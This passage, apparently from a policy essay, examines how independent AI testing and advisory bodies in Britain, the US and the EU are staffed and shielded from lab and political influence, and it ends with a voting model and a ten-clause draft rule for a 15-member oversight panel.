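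The institute still issues warnings. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But a warning about AI in general does little harm to any particular company, and Burnham said that people in the labs were worried too. A harsh report on one developer's model would be a better test of the institute's independence.

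Burnham also proposed that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", check how developers manage risk. Working inside a lab would give them far better evidence than a visit or a questionnaire. But experts who share an office with the people they are checking may come to share their outlook. They would also still need the right to publish. At the same hearing Byrne, an MP, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not say what the company had removed or why, and redactions can have good security reasons. Someone outside the company has to see the full text to settle such disputes.

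### Public staff under political direction

Staffing a testing body with public employees does not protect it from its own government. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, on ABC News, the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

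A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Kratsios co-chairs the president's science council, which is due to report on AI risk. Cairncross is the national cyber director, whose office had asked the labs to withhold models from Britain. If the move went ahead, Kratsios would help direct both the government's testers and the council that ought to use their evidence.

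Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department led to the change. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. The evidence for informal direction comes from two anonymous sources. There is no public example of an altered result, but outsiders would have trouble spotting one because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

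### Independent chairs and separate workshops

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements on transparency, copyright and safety. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to draft it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, took written comments and held meetings on them, and published the final text in July 2025, about two months late.

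Developers belonged to the working groups but also had separate workshops with the chairs. The workshops made sense because only the developers could say whether a proposed test would work on their systems. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access, while other participants had little chance to speak in the large online meetings. Groups representing authors and publishers thought the copyright chapter was far too weak.

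Companies complained that the code asked for too much. Meta refused to sign it, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Complaints from both sides suggest that the developers did not control the text, but they do not show that the chairs found the right balance, because a badly drafted code could also annoy everyone.

The chairs could not make anyone give them information, because the Act's obligations for these models had not yet taken effect. If a lab said that a safeguard was unworkable, the chairs could ask a rival or an academic but could not inspect the lab's records. Publishing detailed minutes of the workshops and offering other groups as many meetings as the labs had would have addressed much of the complaint about access.

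Refusing to sign the code has consequences, unlike refusing to let the British institute test a model. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The AI Office can demand documents from it and can now impose fines. The chairs therefore didn't need every company's consent and could disappoint some of them.

### Writers, governments and reviewers

Independent scientists, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report and have the final say over its content. Governments influence it through an advisory panel, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have commented on drafts as reviewers.

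The British government's membership list for that panel, *International AI Safety Report*, names nominees from the 30 countries invited to the 2023 AI summit, the EU, the UN and the OECD. They advise the chair and promote the findings at home. In July 2025 the list had 31 names and two vacancies. Most members were officials or researchers, but Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer and Mexico the managing director of a company called LobsterTel. Neither company is a frontier developer. A rule that only governments may nominate members therefore does not exclude industry executives.

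A lab can decline to review the draft without stopping publication, and it can withhold unpublished results because the writers have no right to see them. Its cooperation affects the quality of the evidence more than the wording of the conclusions. A company reviewer can correct errors in the draft but may stay silent about those that favour the company. Publishing reviewers' comments with the writers' replies would show which corrections the reviewers offered, but not which ones they left out.

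These arrangements are also less independent of one another than they look. Bengio chaired one of the EU code's working groups, co-chairs the UN panel, advises Canada's government and sits on the advisory board of the British institute, which provides the report's secretariat. Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee to the report's advisory panel, co-chaired another of the code's working groups. This overlap is no evidence of bias, and governments naturally want experienced people, but it makes agreement among these bodies weaker confirmation than agreement among bodies with no people in common.

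### Former lab staff

Appointing people who have left a lab keeps its current employees off the body, but former employees may still hold its shares. Britain was strict about shareholdings when it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and not a former lab employee, to chair its taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his holdings in Anthropic and two other AI companies within the taskforce's scope. The sale used prices from June 2023, when he took the post, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. He also agreed not to profit personally from his shares in Stability AI.

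Such a rule can be very expensive for someone whose shares are rising fast, and some good candidates will refuse the job. But recusal would not be enough for a panel that spends most of its time on a handful of labs. Hogarth kept his job at an investment firm, on condition that he took no part in the firm's decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

Agreements with a former employer can also restrict what a member says. An ordinary confidentiality clause protects trade secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism. OpenAI's old exit agreements contained both, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. The company later released former staff from the ban on criticism. If a panel required candidates to obtain a similar release, a lab could block a candidate by refusing it, so a law that overrides such clauses for members' official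 work would be safer.

Someone who left a lab last month knows its current methods, but may also have friends there, unpaid bonuses and hopes of returning. A cooling-off period before appointment gives these ties time to weaken, but a five-year wait like the US bond board's would lose too much of that knowledge. One year seems a reasonable compromise, with a longer ban on judging the former employer's models.

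Restrictions on later jobs need to start when the new job does. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025), he could not lobby the government or initiate contact with it on the company's behalf for two years after leaving office. He took the job 14 months after leaving, so these conditions covered only about its first ten months. The committee saw no sign that the job was a reward for past decisions, and Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

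Matt Clifford's case was more awkward. He had advised the prime minister on AI and joined the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. In 2026 he took what MPs called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked ministers whether any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). According to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026), Clifford resigned from ARIA within days.

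Ordinary technical staff are harder to keep from returning to the labs, because few other employers want their skills. A long ban would deter recruits, who already accept much lower pay. The government could instead impose a shorter ban and pay them while it lasts. A year's leave at the top British salary would cost £145,000 plus pension, which is little compared with the harm from a leaked test plan.

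### A 15-seat example

Suppose a 15-member panel votes on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and members without ties favour the developer half the time. Pham-Kanter found that US drug advisers with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with advisers without ties. For those who sat on the sponsor's advisory board and no other company's, the figure was 4.97. If the same ratios applied to the panel, a tied member's chance of favouring the developer would rise to about 60% in the first case and 83% in the second.

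The expected number of favourable votes is the sum of each member's chance of voting in favour. With five members at 60% and ten at 50%, it is 3 plus 5, or 8. The chance of a majority is the probability that at least eight of the 15 members vote in favour.

| Tied members | Expected votes, weaker tie | Chance of majority, weaker tie | Expected votes, stronger tie | Chance of majority, stronger tie |
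|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 50% | 7.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 60% | 9.2 | 82% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 70% | 10.8 | 98% |

Five members with the stronger tie sway the result more than ten with the weaker one. A rule that only caps the number of members with ties would not account for this difference.

Recusal removes the tilt but causes other problems. If five tied members withdraw, the remaining ten give the developer a majority 38% of the time, reject its case 38% of the time and split evenly 25% of the time (figures rounded). If ten withdraw, the chance of a favourable majority is 50% again, but three people can decide the matter.

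If a decision still needs eight votes, ten remaining members will reach one in the developer's favour only about 5% of the time, and five never can. Decisions against the developer become just as rare, which helps the developer when a panel has to vote to raise an alarm, as the EU's scientific panel does. Reserve members without ties would prevent this deadlock by restoring the panel to 15.

The calculation treats votes as independent, but they would not be, because members hear the same evidence and influence one another. If the ten members with ties to labs always voted together, the chance of a favourable majority would be 60% or 83%, instead of 70% or 98%. The chance could be higher if they also persuaded their colleagues.

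The odds ratios come from another field, the larger one is imprecise, and neither shows that payments changed anyone's mind. An AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares could be more biased than a drug adviser, while a former employee who left in protest could be biased against the lab. The example also doesn't show which decision is right, and it leaves out the influence of whoever writes the first draft.

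### A draft rule

A law setting up a 15-member panel could contain the following ten clauses. The numbers in them are matters of judgement.

1. Anyone may apply for a seat. Scientific academies, trade unions and civil society groups listed in the law fill six seats, and the minister must appoint from their nominees. American ministers could ignore outside nominators, but German ones cannot ignore the wage federations. The cost is that parliament has to decide which groups to list, and the groups it leaves out will object.

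2. An independent committee shortlists candidates for the other nine seats against published criteria, including experience of training or testing large models. The minister chooses from the shortlist. If a seat stays empty for 90 days, the committee fills it. This limits favouritism and prevents neglect, but it takes longer than a direct appointment and gives the committee considerable power.

3. No member may work for, advise or own shares in a frontier developer. Former employees may join after one year, once they have sold their shares. They may not judge their former employer's models for three years. The panel gets people with fairly recent knowledge and no direct stake, but it loses the most current knowledge and anyone unwilling to sell.

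4. Members publish their jobs, payments, shares and grants from the past five years, with sources, dates and amounts. The declaration covers money from companies, charities and governments, as well as their employers' clients. Using one standard makes it harder for an official to call only opponents conflicted. Members and their families lose some privacy, and a few experts will decline for that reason.

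5. A member with a conflict withdraws from the drafting, discussion and vote, and a reserve member takes over. An ethics officer who does not report to the minister decides disputed cases and publishes any waiver before the meeting. This avoids the deadlock in the 15-seat example. The government has to recruit and pay reserve members it may rarely need.

6. Members serve one five-year term, and three seats fall vacant each year. Nobody has to please a minister to win reappointment, and no government can replace the whole panel at once by waiting for terms to expire. But the panel loses good members after five years, and a former lab engineer's knowledge may be out of date long before then.

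7. An independent tribunal may remove members for serious misconduct, hidden conflicts or persistent absence, but not for their opinions. A member who leaves without such a finding may stay until a successor arrives through the same nomination route. This would have made the dismissal of the US vaccine committee much harder. It also makes a lazy or quarrelsome member difficult to replace, and American courts might not accept the limit if the panel's advice had legal force.

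8. The panel's own staff write the first drafts. Lab employees may give evidence and comment, but they may not draft or join the staff on secondment. Members and senior staff spend a paid year away from frontier developers after they leave. These rules deal with the route that chemical companies used, and with the temptation of a future job. They require salaries well above normal public pay, and the panel will sometimes make technical mistakes that a lab employee would have avoided.

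9. Each report states where its main evidence came from, whether the developer selected it and whether anyone else has repeated the result. The panel publishes companies' comments, its replies and each member's vote. Readers can then check whether a finding rests on a developer's word and whether ties predict votes. Publication takes time, security will require some redactions, and members may be less willing to change their minds in public.

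10. The panel chooses its own inquiries as well as answering the government's questions. Five members can require a developer to provide documents, incident records or access to an unreleased model, subject to appeal to a court. Members and reserves taking part in the decision may read the material in a secure room, and a developer that refuses faces fines. This goes further than the EU panel's power to request information, which depends on the AI Office's agreement. It creates a risk of leaks, and a country whose main developers are abroad may find that another government tells them not to cooperate.
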